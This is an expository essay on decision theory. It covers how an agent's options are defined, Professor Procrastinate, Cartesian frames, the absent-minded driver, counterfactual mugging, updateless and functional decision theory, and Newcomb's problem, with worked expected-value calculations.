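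A demon might watch your brain, ready to strike you down if you are about to make a certain decision. This poses a problem because the demon removes your ability to make that decision without changing anything in your mind. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone obstructed in this way. Koon answers with a man who seems to have three options: invest his savings, spend them on lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. Unknown to him, a guardian angel would stop him from choosing the woodchipper. He buys the tickets, and it would be odd to excuse him from criticism because of an angel who did nothing. Hedden later limited the exemption to agents who are cut off from what looks like their best option. Koon then replaces the angel with an imp that blocks only the investment, so the exemption applies, yet the man would still be irrational to choose the woodchipper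 over the lottery tickets.

Koon's more general argument is that Hedden's two conditions together leave nobody with any options at all.

1. Whatever state your mind is in, there could be someone in the same state who is about to die, perhaps under a bus he hasn't seen.
2. Even making a decision takes some time, so this person can't carry out any option before he dies.
3. If options require ability, he has no options.
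4. If people in the same mental state have the same options, you have none either.

Since people clearly have options, we must drop one of the conditions. Koon keeps the ability condition, because without it we could be at fault for not doing things we can't do, such as curing cancer. He concludes that options depend partly on the world outside the agent's mind, and that the main reason for restricting them to decisions no longer holds.

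Koon instead counts as options combinations of the smallest movements an agent can consciously control, including movements of attention. Each combination specifies what every muscle and mental faculty does over a short interval, so setting off for Damascus with the left foot is a different option from setting off with the right. The list of options is far too long to write out, though Koon thinks any complete account, including Hedden's, will have this problem. A harder problem is that an agent may be unsure whether its muscles will move as it intends, since Schwarz's point about the arms applies to small movements as well as large ones.

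Schwarz doesn't think that decisions, as we ordinarily describe them, solve the problem either. The marksman decides to shoot at the target, but that description fits thousands of different shots, and he may not be certain exactly what he has decided. Schwarz's solution comes from robotics. A robot's decision system selects a motor command, and the result depends on whether the floor is slippery or a wall is in the way. Schwarz represents each command by a label, X*, that describes nothing. The robot learns from experience how likely various movements are given X*. For example, it might learn that it will move left with probability 0.8 and stay in place with probability 0.2, and revise those figures when the floor is wet. People have analogous internal states that control what they do, and their options are the labels for those states.

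Schwarz's account gives Emmy, the agent inside her world, something like Alexei's controller, but with unmarked buttons whose effects she has to learn. Jeffrey had treated acts as ordinary parts of nature. Schwarz thinks this is not quite right from the agent's point of view, because the labels don't stand for ways the natural world might be. He sets aside cases in which something, such as a demon, blocks one of the internal states, and he admits that merely suspecting such a demon causes trouble. If the demon would strike you before you could decide to turn left, then its presence is incompatible with your deciding to turn left, so the calculation gives you no reason to avoid that decision. The labels also don't restore the missing conditional probabilities for an agent that can predict which label it will choose.

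### Professor Procrastinate

Options can also be longer or shorter. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper she will soon present when applying for jobs. If he accepts and writes the review, she will get a first-rate job. If he declines, she will get weaker comments from somebody else and a second-rate job. If he accepts and doesn't write the review, she will get no job. He can accept and then write it, but if he accepted, he wouldn't write it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original version of this case to Holly Smith in 1978. The best-known discussion of the case is in Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986).

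Suppose accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing is worth 0. If Procrastinate's options are accepting and declining, he ought to decline, because he wouldn't write if he accepted. If, with the same facts about him and the student, "accept and write" counts as a single option, he ought to take it, which requires him to accept.

Possibilists say that Procrastinate ought to accept, because an agent ought to do whatever belongs to the best course of action it could follow over the rest of its life, and accepting belongs to that course. Actualists say that he ought to decline, because they compare what would in fact happen after each act. The two sides can agree about everything Procrastinate is able to do and still disagree about which of those things are relevant options.

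The main objection to possibilism is that following its advice can lead to disaster. Possibilists say Procrastinate ought to accept, however terrible it would be if he accepted and then didn't write. A friend who knew him well would surely tell him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, replies that good advice needn't be true. If a child always does the opposite of what we tell him, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right, though he ought to turn right. Possibilists add that Procrastinate may have a conditional obligation to decline, given that he isn't going to write. The two sides can therefore agree on what to tell him while still disagreeing about whether he does anything wrong by declining.

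If actualism counts both the short and the long options, it implies that Procrastinate ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and write, but he can't do both. Jackson and Pargetter accept both verdicts. In a passage reproduced in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they argue that he could still do everything he ought to do. If he did accept and write, it would be false that he wouldn't write after accepting, so the reason for declining would disappear. Hedden points out that this doesn't help when what someone ought to do depends on his beliefs. Writing the review would make it false that Procrastinate wouldn't write, but it can't change what he believes now, when he has to answer the invitation.

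Jackson and Pargetter also separate choosing an option set from evaluating the options in it. According to a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), the right set depends on which question one wants to answer. This explains how both verdicts can be correct, but Procrastinate still needs to know which question he should ask.

Other actualists restrict the options so that the conflict doesn't arise. Smith came to think that the relevant options are what an agent would do later if it wanted to now. If Procrastinate's resolve would last until it was time to write, then "accept and write" is an option for him. If he would fail to write no matter what he intended today, it isn't an option, and he ought to decline. In *What Are Our Options?*, Douglas Portmore defends the related view that an agent's options at a given time are, roughly, what it can secure then.

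Hedden's theory of decisions also yields a single list of options. Procrastinate believes that he wouldn't carry out a decision to accept and write, so on Bratman's account he can't make that decision. The best decision he can make is to decline. Hedden says that he may still deserve criticism for being weak-willed, or for believing without good evidence that he is. If his evidence was good but misleading, and he wasn't to blame for it, he has done nothing irrational.

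If the purpose is to help him decide, it seems better to restrict the options to what he can secure now, because this gives a single answer that he can act on. It also treats his later self much like a colleague, in that he has to predict whether he will write tomorrow.

### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, developed a formal way to draw the line between an agent and its surroundings in different places. Given a set W of possible worlds, a Cartesian frame is a triple

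C = (A, E, ·)

A is the set of acts available to the agent, and E is the set of states of the environment, which can include what other agents do. The dot is a function that takes an act a and a state e and returns a world, a · e. A frame is therefore a decision table with acts as rows, environment states as columns and worlds in the cells.

Each way of dividing the world into an agent and an environment gives a different frame. Within a frame, the agent is separate from its environment and free to choose any row. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) describes this as a dualistic division of a world in which the agent is still embedded.

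The choice of W determines how finely the frame distinguishes acts. Setting off on the left foot and setting off on the right are different rows if the worlds record which foot a traveller puts forward first, but the rows may be identical if the worlds record only where she arrives and when. Garrabrant and colleagues treat frames that differ only by duplicate rows or columns as equivalent, which makes Koon's enormous list more manageable. But the best act in a coarse description may not be the best in a finer one, a problem that the statistician Leonard Savage raised about simplified decision tables.

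Procrastinate's case shows how one frame can become another. Start with a frame whose rows are "accept and write", "accept and don't write" and "decline", and whose environment has a single state. "Accept and write" wins with 10. Now divide the rows into those that begin with accepting and the one that begins with declining. Leave the agent the choice between these groups, and move the choice within each group into the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues call this operation externalizing. It produces the following frame, with the values of the worlds in the cells:

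| | He would write if he accepted | He would not write if he accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 | 0 |
| Decline | 5 | 5 |

Another operation, assuming, removes columns. If we assume that he wouldn't write, declining wins by 5 to 0, which is the actualist's answer.

#### Two frames for the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible worlds: CC, CD, DC and DD. The row player's choice comes first, and C stands for cooperation. In the usual frame, the agent is the row player and the column player belongs to the environment, so A contains the row player's two acts and E contains the column player's. The numbers are the row player's payoffs.

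| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | CC: 2 | CD: 0 |
| Row defects | DC: 3 | DD: 1 |

As before, defection has a higher payoff in each column, so it is dominant in this frame, meaning it is better in every state of the environment.

For the other frame, let A = {both cooperate, both defect} and let E contain a single state, e.

| | e |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | CC: 2 |
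| Both defect | DD: 1 |

Cooperation is now optimal, even though the payoffs are the same, because the agent's choice determines what both players do, so the worlds CD and DC are no longer possible.

Both frames come from a larger one in which the two players form a team that can choose any of the four worlds. Externalizing the column player's choice gives the usual frame. Committing, which deletes some of the agent's acts, gives the frame in which cooperation wins when the deleted acts are the two in which the players choose differently. In the team's frame, the row player does best with DC, where her payoff is 3. So if acts are judged by the row player's payoff, treating the players as one agent isn't enough to favour cooperation. There must also be a reason to delete the mismatched acts, such as a binding agreement to act alike, or the players being such close copies that they always choose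 alike, as in the twin version of the dilemma.

If the copies are imperfect, we need a different table. A is again the row player's two acts, but the environment's states are now "the choices match" and "the choices differ".

| | The choices match | The choices differ |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | CC: 2 | CD: 0 |
| Row defects | DD: 1 | DC: 3 |

This is also a Cartesian frame over the same four worlds. The rows are the same as in the usual frame, but when the row player considers changing her choice, she holds fixed whether the two acts match instead of what the column player does. If the choices match with probability m, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m, so cooperation is better whenever m is above 3/4.

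In the terms used earlier, the rows of a frame are the choice set and its columns represent the counterfactual rule. Any of these tables is mathematically valid, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one over another. It also doesn't determine which side is the agent, since swapping A and E in the usual frame gives the column player's frame. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant's earlier presentation, treats this symmetry as a key feature.

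Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities and a full theory of utility to later work, so their framework can't yet express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility. Even with those additions, someone would have to decide which frame to use. A player who picks the frame with only CC and DD assumes that her opponent can't defect when she cooperates. If she cooperates and her opponent defects anyway, she gets 0.

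## Should an agent evaluate single acts or whole policies?

An agent can choose a policy at the start and carry it out, or it can evaluate each act when the time comes. In standard decision problems, the two methods lead to the same choices. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) states this as a known result for agents with perfect recall, who remember everything they have observed and done. For such an agent, a policy is optimal exactly when the agent never has reason to abandon it along the way. The methods can lead to different choices if the agent forgets things, or if somebody predicts what it will do. Both can happen to an embedded agent, because its memory is physical and can fail, and others can study how it works.

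### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The two exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. He therefore can't plan to do one thing at the first exit and something else at the second.

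If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always drives on he gets 1. He can do better by randomising. Suppose he drives on with probability p at each junction. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Tossing a coin at each junction is worth 1.25. The best plan is to drive on with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

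A randomised policy rarely beats every fixed one. Isbell proved in 1957 that this can happen only when an agent may face the same situation twice in one run without knowing it. Otherwise, the expected payoff changes linearly with each probability, so the agent loses nothing by setting that probability to 0 or 1. The driver's payoff instead contains p² because the same p applies at both junctions.

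Now the driver reaches a junction. He has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would reach one. On 300 trips with this plan, he would reach the first junction 300 times and the second 200 times, so he gives probability 3/5 to its being the first. He then reconsiders p, on the assumption that the new value will apply here and at any later junction. If this is the second junction, he expects 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p, so overall he expects

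3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping p at 2/3. He wants to abandon the plan he made in the bar, though neither his preferences nor his information has changed.

He would regret switching to 1/3, because doing so at every junction gives him 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 per trip on average, no more than if he never took an exit. His belief is also out of date after the switch, because a driver who drives on with probability 1/3 is at the first junction 3/4 of the time. With that belief, the best p is 1/2. If he keeps updating his belief and choosing again, his next p is 5/12, and p eventually settles at 4/9. This is the only policy that this method would not lead him to revise, and it is worth about 1.19 per trip, less than he would get by tossing a coin at each junction.

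The conflict also arises if he can't randomise. His best plan is then to drive on, which leads him to give each junction probability 1/2. Exiting now seems to be worth 2, twice as much as the motel. But if he exits at junctions, this must be the first one, where exiting is worth 0, so he should drive on after all. Piccione and Rubinstein later wrote that they found the paradox strongest in this form.

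### Changing only the present act

*The Absent-Minded Driver* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) denies that there is a paradox. In their view, a driver at one junction controls only what he does there. The same reasoning will determine what he does at the other junction, but he can't change that now. He should therefore compare his two options while holding the chance of driving on at the other junction fixed at 2/3.

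Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Drive on: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Driving on and exiting are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. If he would drive on at the other junction with some other probability q, driving on now would be worth (4 − 6q)/(1 + q) more than exiting. The numerator is the slope of 4q − 3q², the plan's value. So driving on is the better act whenever a higher chance of driving on would improve the plan, and the two are equally good only at q = 2/3.

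Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in any decision problem, every policy that is optimal in advance passes this test. But some policies that pass are not optimal. Suppose the first exit were worth 1, the second 0 and driving past both 4. The best policy is never to exit, but always exiting also passes the test. A driver who always exits knows that he is at the first junction, and if he drove on just this once, he would exit at the second and get 0 instead of 1. Aumann and colleagues accept that a driver can coordinate his choices only before he sets out.

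*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) calls a policy that passes the test a CDT equilibrium, because the agent asks what a single change would cause if it played as before everywhere else. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) states that every game with imperfect recall has such an equilibrium if players can randomise. CDT equilibria are also easier to search for than optimal policies. Deciding even approximately whether any policy reaches a given value is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

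The driver has now had three different choice sets:

| What he chooses | What he holds fixed | Chance of driving on |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for the whole trip | Nothing he does on the trip | 2/3 |
| One rule for this junction and any later one | His belief about which junction this is | 1/3 |
| One act, at this junction | That belief, and his behaviour at the other junction | 2/3 is stable |

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their reply to commentaries, Piccione and Rubinstein stress that rationality is always relative to a set of alternatives. They don't see why the third choice set should be the only legitimate one. The driver will face identical circumstances at the next junction, so they question why he should treat a change now as a one-off that tells him nothing about what he will do there.

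Some of the other commentaries recover 2/3 by restricting what the driver can revise. Joseph Halpern lets him change his plan only at the first junction. Itzhak Gilboa replaces him with two agents who are equally likely to reach the first junction and who each take the other's behaviour as given. In Gilboa's game, driving on with probability 2/3 is the only equilibrium in which both agents use the same strategy. In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always drives on. Its expected payoff is 2, because the agent who drives on comes first half the time, but the driver can't copy it because he can't tell the junctions apart.

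Piccione and Rubinstein also suggest that the driver's second calculation breaks the usual rule that states should be independent of acts, because he can be at the second junction only if he drove on at the first. They think he should obviously stick to the plan, but they are unsure how he should reason at the junction.

### Matching beliefs to a decision theory

The driver's probability of 3/5 for being at the first junction came from counting junctions. Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a method that counts trips. It takes the probability that each kind of trip had in advance and divides it equally among the junctions on that trip. Under the plan with p = 2/3, a third of trips end at the first junction and two thirds reach both. The first junction therefore gets 1/3 plus half of 2/3, which is 2/3.

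Piccione and Rubinstein don't commit to either method, but they show that counting trips can cost an agent money. Suppose a fair coin sends an agent down a road with one junction or a road with two, and the agent never exits. At every junction someone offers it a bet that wins $1.10 on the short road and loses $1 on the long one. An agent that counts trips gives each road probability 1/2, so the bet looks worth 5 cents. But on the long road it accepts the bet twice and loses $2, so accepting costs it an average of 45 cents per trip. An agent that counts junctions gives the short road probability 1/3 and turns the bet down.

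The agent that loses money here evaluates one bet at a time, as CDT recommends. If it used EDT, it would treat accepting now as evidence that it accepts at the other junction too. It would then expect to win $1.10 or lose $2 with equal probability, and it would refuse. The same pattern appears when the driver chooses his probability of driving on:

| | Counts junctions | Counts trips |
|---|---|---|
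| CDT: only the present act changes | 2/3 | about 0.74 |
| EDT: the present choice is evidence about the other junction | about 0.53 | 2/3 |

An evidential driver who counts trips expects 4p − 3p², the value of the plan. One who counts junctions expects 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p), which peaks when p is about 0.53. A commenter who derived this figure in an online discussion pointed out that it counts a trip through both junctions twice, though the driver receives only one payoff. Both mismatched pairings do slightly worse than the best plan, which is worth about 1.33 a trip. Driving on with probability 0.74 is worth about 1.32, and with probability 0.53 about 1.28.

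So whether the driver should count junctions or trips depends on how he evaluates his options. *Imperfect-Recall Games* traces research on which combinations of a decision theory and a way of forming beliefs protect an agent from a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. This research includes a 2022 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer.

### Counterfactual mugging

The driver's case for keeping his plan rests partly on the fact that he learns nothing on the road. In Vladimir Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the agent does learn something. Omega, a perfectly honest being who can predict what people would do, has tossed a fair coin, and it came up tails. Omega now asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent had never heard of the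 game before, will never meet Omega again, and gains nothing by paying.

Considered before the toss, a policy of paying on tails is worth

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950

dollars, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, the act of paying simply loses $100. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents that follow CDT or EDT both refuse at that point, though both would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked them beforehand. In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends taking only a closed box and leaving an open one that holds $1,000, because the agent doesn't know what is in the closed box and its choice is evidence about that. Here the agent already knows how the coin landed.

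Evaluating policies instead of acts doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to pay. If the agent knows that the coin landed tails, the policy "pay on tails" costs $100 for certain, just as the act of paying does. To justify paying, the agent has to evaluate policies and do so from the standpoint it would have had before the toss, when "pay on tails" has an expected value of $4,950.

### Updateless choice

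In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed a method that makes both changes, which became known as updateless decision theory. Dai describes an agent as a program S whose input X contains all its memories and observations. For each possible output, the agent works out how every world it cares about would go if S returned that output on X. It weights the results by the probabilities it gave those worlds before it observed anything. The method evaluates an algorithm's outputs, as FDT does, but it also keeps counting the worlds that X rules out, which a Bayesian would set aside.

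In counterfactual mugging, the agent's output on "tails" affects its payoff in two worlds. If the coin lands tails, paying costs the agent $100. If it lands heads, Omega predicts what the agent would do on tails and gives it $10,000 if it would pay. Each world has probability 1/2, so paying on tails has an expected gain of $4,950, and the agent pays.

In most situations, this agent behaves like one that updates. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent states the probability that the next ball is red and is scored on accuracy. After two red balls, a Bayesian answers 3/8. The updateless agent considers every order in which the balls could be drawn, but its answer to "two reds so far" affects its score only in orders that begin with two reds. The next ball is red in 3/8 of those, so it also answers 3/8. The two agents can differ only when an output affects worlds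 in which the agent never sees the input, as happens when Omega predicts that output.

Dai's original method chose the output for one input at a time. This doesn't always work. Suppose two copies of an agent, one shown the number 1 and the other the number 2, win a prize only if they give different answers. Considered alone, neither answer to "1" is better than the other. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the revised version, in which the agent evaluates whole policies:

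EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over all E

Here f is a policy, E is a complete history of the worlds the agent cares about, M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. The agent finds the best policy without looking at its input, then applies that policy to the input. The copies can both choose "A to 1, B to 2" and win.

For the absent-minded driver, this method returns the plan he made in the bar. In his post on the driver, Dai notes that the method never uses the probability of being at the first junction. He also points out a difficulty for the test that Aumann and colleagues propose. If the driver can't randomise, neither always driving on nor always exiting passes the test, because a driver following either plan would gain by doing the opposite at his current junction.

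#### Ignoring what one has learned

The obvious objection is that the agent in front of Omega knows the coin landed tails and ignores this. One commenter on Nesov's post asks why anyone would use an old prior when they have better information. Nesov makes the case harder by adding that the coin may be deterministic, in which case no one receives the $10,000 in any other branch of reality.

Defenders of paying reply that an agent who would refuse on tails gets nothing on heads. Before the toss, any agent would want to be the sort that pays, and it can't be that sort without paying when the coin lands tails. This is a good argument for having the disposition, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do after seeing tails, because the disposition benefits only those whose coin landed heads.

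An agent with some warning could bind itself. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if it refuses to pay Omega, which makes paying the better choice even by ordinary standards. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) applies a similar contract to Newcomb's problem. In its version, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing $1,000. Before the prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. A CDT agent signs because it then expects $700,000 instead of $501,000. An EDT agent would take only the closed box anyway, so it does not buy the contract.

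But Nesov's agent had no warning, so the reply from prior commitment relies on a promise that nobody made. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* accepts this and presents paying as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration that is separate from decision theory but leads to the same recommendations. This makes paying less strange, since people do keep agreements that no longer benefit them. The reframing also gives up the claim that paying is the better choice for the agent as it now is, and a critic can ask what the agent owes a past self that never knew about the deal.

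A symmetric version of the game removes the bad luck. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and hands over $10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. Agents who pay always end up with $9,900, and agents who refuse end up with nothing. This seems to favour updateless choice, but an EDT agent could also pay, because its paying on tails is evidence that it would have paid on heads, and it doesn't yet know whether it will get the $10,000.

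#### Which prior?

An updateless agent needs a particular earlier standpoint from which to judge policies. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from. In Nesov's case, paying is the better policy whenever the prior probability of heads is above 1/101, or about 1%, so the exact figure hardly matters. But if Omega had used a fact of arithmetic instead of a coin, an agent that had never doubted that fact would have no earlier standpoint from which paying looked good.

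The prior also has to cover other beings the agent might have met. A commenter on Nesov's post introduces No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability r and Omega with probability 1 − r, then paying is worth $4,950(1 − r) and refusing is worth $10,000r. Paying is the better policy only if r is below 99/299, or about 33%.

Other commenters answer that by the time Omega asks for the money, the agent can be sure that Omega exists, while No-mega is still a possibility. But this answer has the agent update on Omega's existence and not on the coin, even though it learned about both at once, in the same conversation. A full account of updateless choice would have to explain which observations the agent sets aside.

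### Acts and policies as evidence

An agent can also evaluate whole policies while still updating on what it sees. Everitt and colleagues extend EDT and CDT to agents that alternate between acting and observing. In their model, a hidden state of the world can influence both what the agent observes and what it does. The agent gives some probability to each of its own possible acts, and never zero, which avoids the undefined 0/0. The value of following a policy after a history h, beginning with act a, is

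V(h, a) = Σ P(e) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)], summed over all observations e

where u(e) is the utility of the next observation and V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with the policy after it. The theories differ only in how they calculate P(e):

| Theory | Probability of the next observation |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(e \| h, a) |
| Policy-evidential | P(e \| h, a, and the rest of the policy) |
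| Causal | P(e \| h, do(a)) |

An action-evidential agent treats only its next act as evidence about the hidden state, while a policy-evidential agent also counts the later acts it plans. CDT instead uses do(a), which supposes that someone sets the act from outside, so the act carries no evidence about the hidden state. CDT has no separate policy version, because setting later acts this way gives no evidence about an earlier observation. Anyone who defines a best response for evidential agents has to decide how much of an agent's behaviour to count as evidence.

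One example, a version of Newcomb's problem, shows how a policy-evidential agent differs from an updateless one. The agent may look inside the closed box before choosing, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. For a policy-evidential agent, the policy "look, then take only the closed box whatever is in it" is worth $990,000, the same as taking only that box without looking. Yet the agent won't look, because it knows it wouldn't carry out the policy. If it saw the million, it would update, and taking both boxes would then be worth $1,000 more. An updateless agent could look safely, because it would still evaluate the policy from its standpoint before looking.

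The two evidential theories disagree in a case about toxoplasmosis, an infection that in this example makes people fond of cats. Half of all agents have the parasite, and a doctor can cure it for a fee of 4. An infected agent that skips the doctor loses 10 and has a 1/5 chance of meeting a kitten, which it would pet with probability 4/5. A healthy agent always meets the kitten and pets it with probability 1/5. Petting is worth 1, but both kinds of evidential agent would refuse to pet the kitten, because petting is evidence of infection.

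Both therefore compare seeing the doctor, worth −4, with skipping the doctor and not petting. For the action-evidential agent, skipping the doctor says nothing about whether it is infected. It expects to fall ill without meeting a kitten with probability 2/5. Otherwise it meets a kitten and doesn't pet it, after which its probability of infection is 1/21. The total is

2/5 × (−10) + 3/5 × (−10/21) = −30/7, or about −4.3

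so it sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent also takes into account, before it has met any kitten, that it wouldn't pet one. This lowers its probability of falling ill without meeting a kitten from 2/5 to 10/31, and the total becomes

10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) = −110/31, or about −3.5

so it stays away.

The disagreement depends on a second act that has no effect. In the model, an agent performs this act after falling ill without meeting a kitten, and each of its two options has probability 1/2. A policy must specify the act, so only half of those histories match any given policy, which makes illness look less likely. If we remove the act, the probability of falling ill without meeting a kitten rises to 20/41, skipping the doctor is worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent sees the doctor as well.

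Everitt and colleagues explain the verdict informally by saying that the agent takes its unwillingness to pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy. By that reasoning, if a fifth of infected agents and four fifths of healthy ones are disposed not to pet kittens, an agent with this disposition has a 20% chance of being infected, and skipping the doctor is worth −2. The formula gives a different answer because it conditions on what the agent actually does, and most infected agents never meet a kitten. Anyone who treats a policy as evidence therefore has to choose whether to condition on the agent's actual behavior or on its disposition.

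## Does the agent choose an act, the output of its algorithm, or its program?

A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation but not how it decides. Two players may act alike because they run the same algorithm or by coincidence, and the difference plausibly matters when one of them considers acting differently. Some theorists therefore let the agent choose among outputs of its algorithm, or let a designer choose among whole programs, instead of comparing acts. Newcomb's problem and a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins illustrate how this changes the analysis.

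### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take both an open box that contains $1,000 and a closed box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, or she can take only the closed box. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Nothing she does now can change what is in the closed box.

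| | Closed box is full | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

For an EDT agent, taking only the closed box is evidence that the predictor expected it. She gives probability 0.99 to the box being full if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

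So she takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that her act has no effect on the contents, so she uses the same probability p of a full box for both options. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 whatever p is.

A CDT agent who understands her own reasoning knows that she will take both boxes, so her p is about 0.01. She values taking both at 11,000, as an EDT agent would. The two agents disagree only about the option she rejects, taking one box, which she values at 10,000 and an EDT agent would value at 990,000.

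The predictor's accuracy makes no difference to the CDT agent, but how he achieves it could. If he waited until she reached for both boxes and then removed the million through a trapdoor, her act would cause the loss, so she would take only the closed box. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes in the original problem and 31% favoured taking one.

### The twin dilemma

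David Lewis argued in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma between two sufficiently similar players is a Newcomb problem. Each player in effect fills the other's closed box by cooperating, or defects and takes a small sure gain on top of whatever is in her own box. Yudkowsky and Soares use payoffs that make the match exact. Their players are psychological twins who reason the same way but decide in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

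Suppose the other player's act matches the agent's with probability r. An EDT agent takes r to be the same whichever act she chooses. With the smaller Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from earlier, she therefore cooperates when r is above 3/4, as in the frame for imperfect copies. A CDT agent takes the other player's act as fixed, so she always defects, even if r is 1.

The threshold depends on the stakes. If the other player's cooperation is worth B and defecting adds a sure gain of s, an EDT agent cooperates when

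r > 1/2 + s/(2B)

In the small version, B is 2 and s is 1, so the threshold is 3/4. In the dollar version and in Newcomb's problem, B is 1,000,000 and s is 1,000, so it is 0.5005. An EDT agent would leave the $1,000 behind even if the predictor were barely more accurate than a coin toss.

The EDT agent uses r regardless of why the choices match, while the CDT agent ignores r unless her act causes the match.

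### Varying the output of a function

In functional decision theory (FDT), the reason for a correlation matters. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the world that both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. Neither answer causes the other. They agree because both calculators compute the same sum. If both calculators are also pink, that may be a coincidence, in which case one would still be pink if the other had been green.

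In FDT's terminology, when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. Two calculators' answers to the same sum are linked in this way, but their colours are not. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's answer would write something else if the answer were different.

A CDT agent considers what would happen if her physical act were different, while an FDT agent considers what would happen if her decision function gave a different output everywhere it is computed, including in her twin's head and in any accurate model of her that a predictor has built.

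1. The agent starts with probabilities P and a graph G. The graph shows how things in the world depend on one another and on the outputs of mathematical functions.
2. She finds the point in the graph that represents the output of her own decision function, given P, G and her observations x.
3. For each act a, she sets that output to a, changes everything that depends on it, and leaves the rest alone.
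4. She performs the act for which the resulting expected utility is highest.

In symbols, where V is the utility of the outcome:

FDT(P, G, x) = arg max E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)), for a in A

FDT appears on both sides of the formula that defines it, but this circularity is harmless. On the right side, "FDT" is a label in the agent's model for an output she hasn't yet worked out, and a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

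In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act and the prediction both depend on her decision function. If it returns "one box", the closed box is 99% likely to be full, and if it returns "both boxes", the closed box is 99% likely to be empty. The expected values are 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, the same as for an EDT agent, so she takes one box. She thinks it makes no sense to vary her act without varying the prediction, because both have the same source, but she doesn't believe that her act causally affects the past.

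#### Where FDT and EDT differ

The standard case for separating FDT from EDT is the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and, in 99% of cases, gives them a fatal cancer. Among people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. Smoking is worth 1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth 1,000,000.

An EDT agent who regards smoking as a sure sign of the lesion has the same numbers as before, with "smoke" replacing "take both boxes" and "no cancer" replacing "full". She values abstaining at 990,000 and smoking at 11,000, so she abstains. A lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision function, so an FDT agent uses the same risk of cancer for both options and smokes. A CDT agent also smokes.

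Yudkowsky and Soares consider the lesion case badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it. The correlation misleads an EDT agent only if she doesn't know how much she likes smoking and doesn't know that the people around her make decisions differently from her. The case still shows how FDT and EDT can assign different values when every probability is the same.

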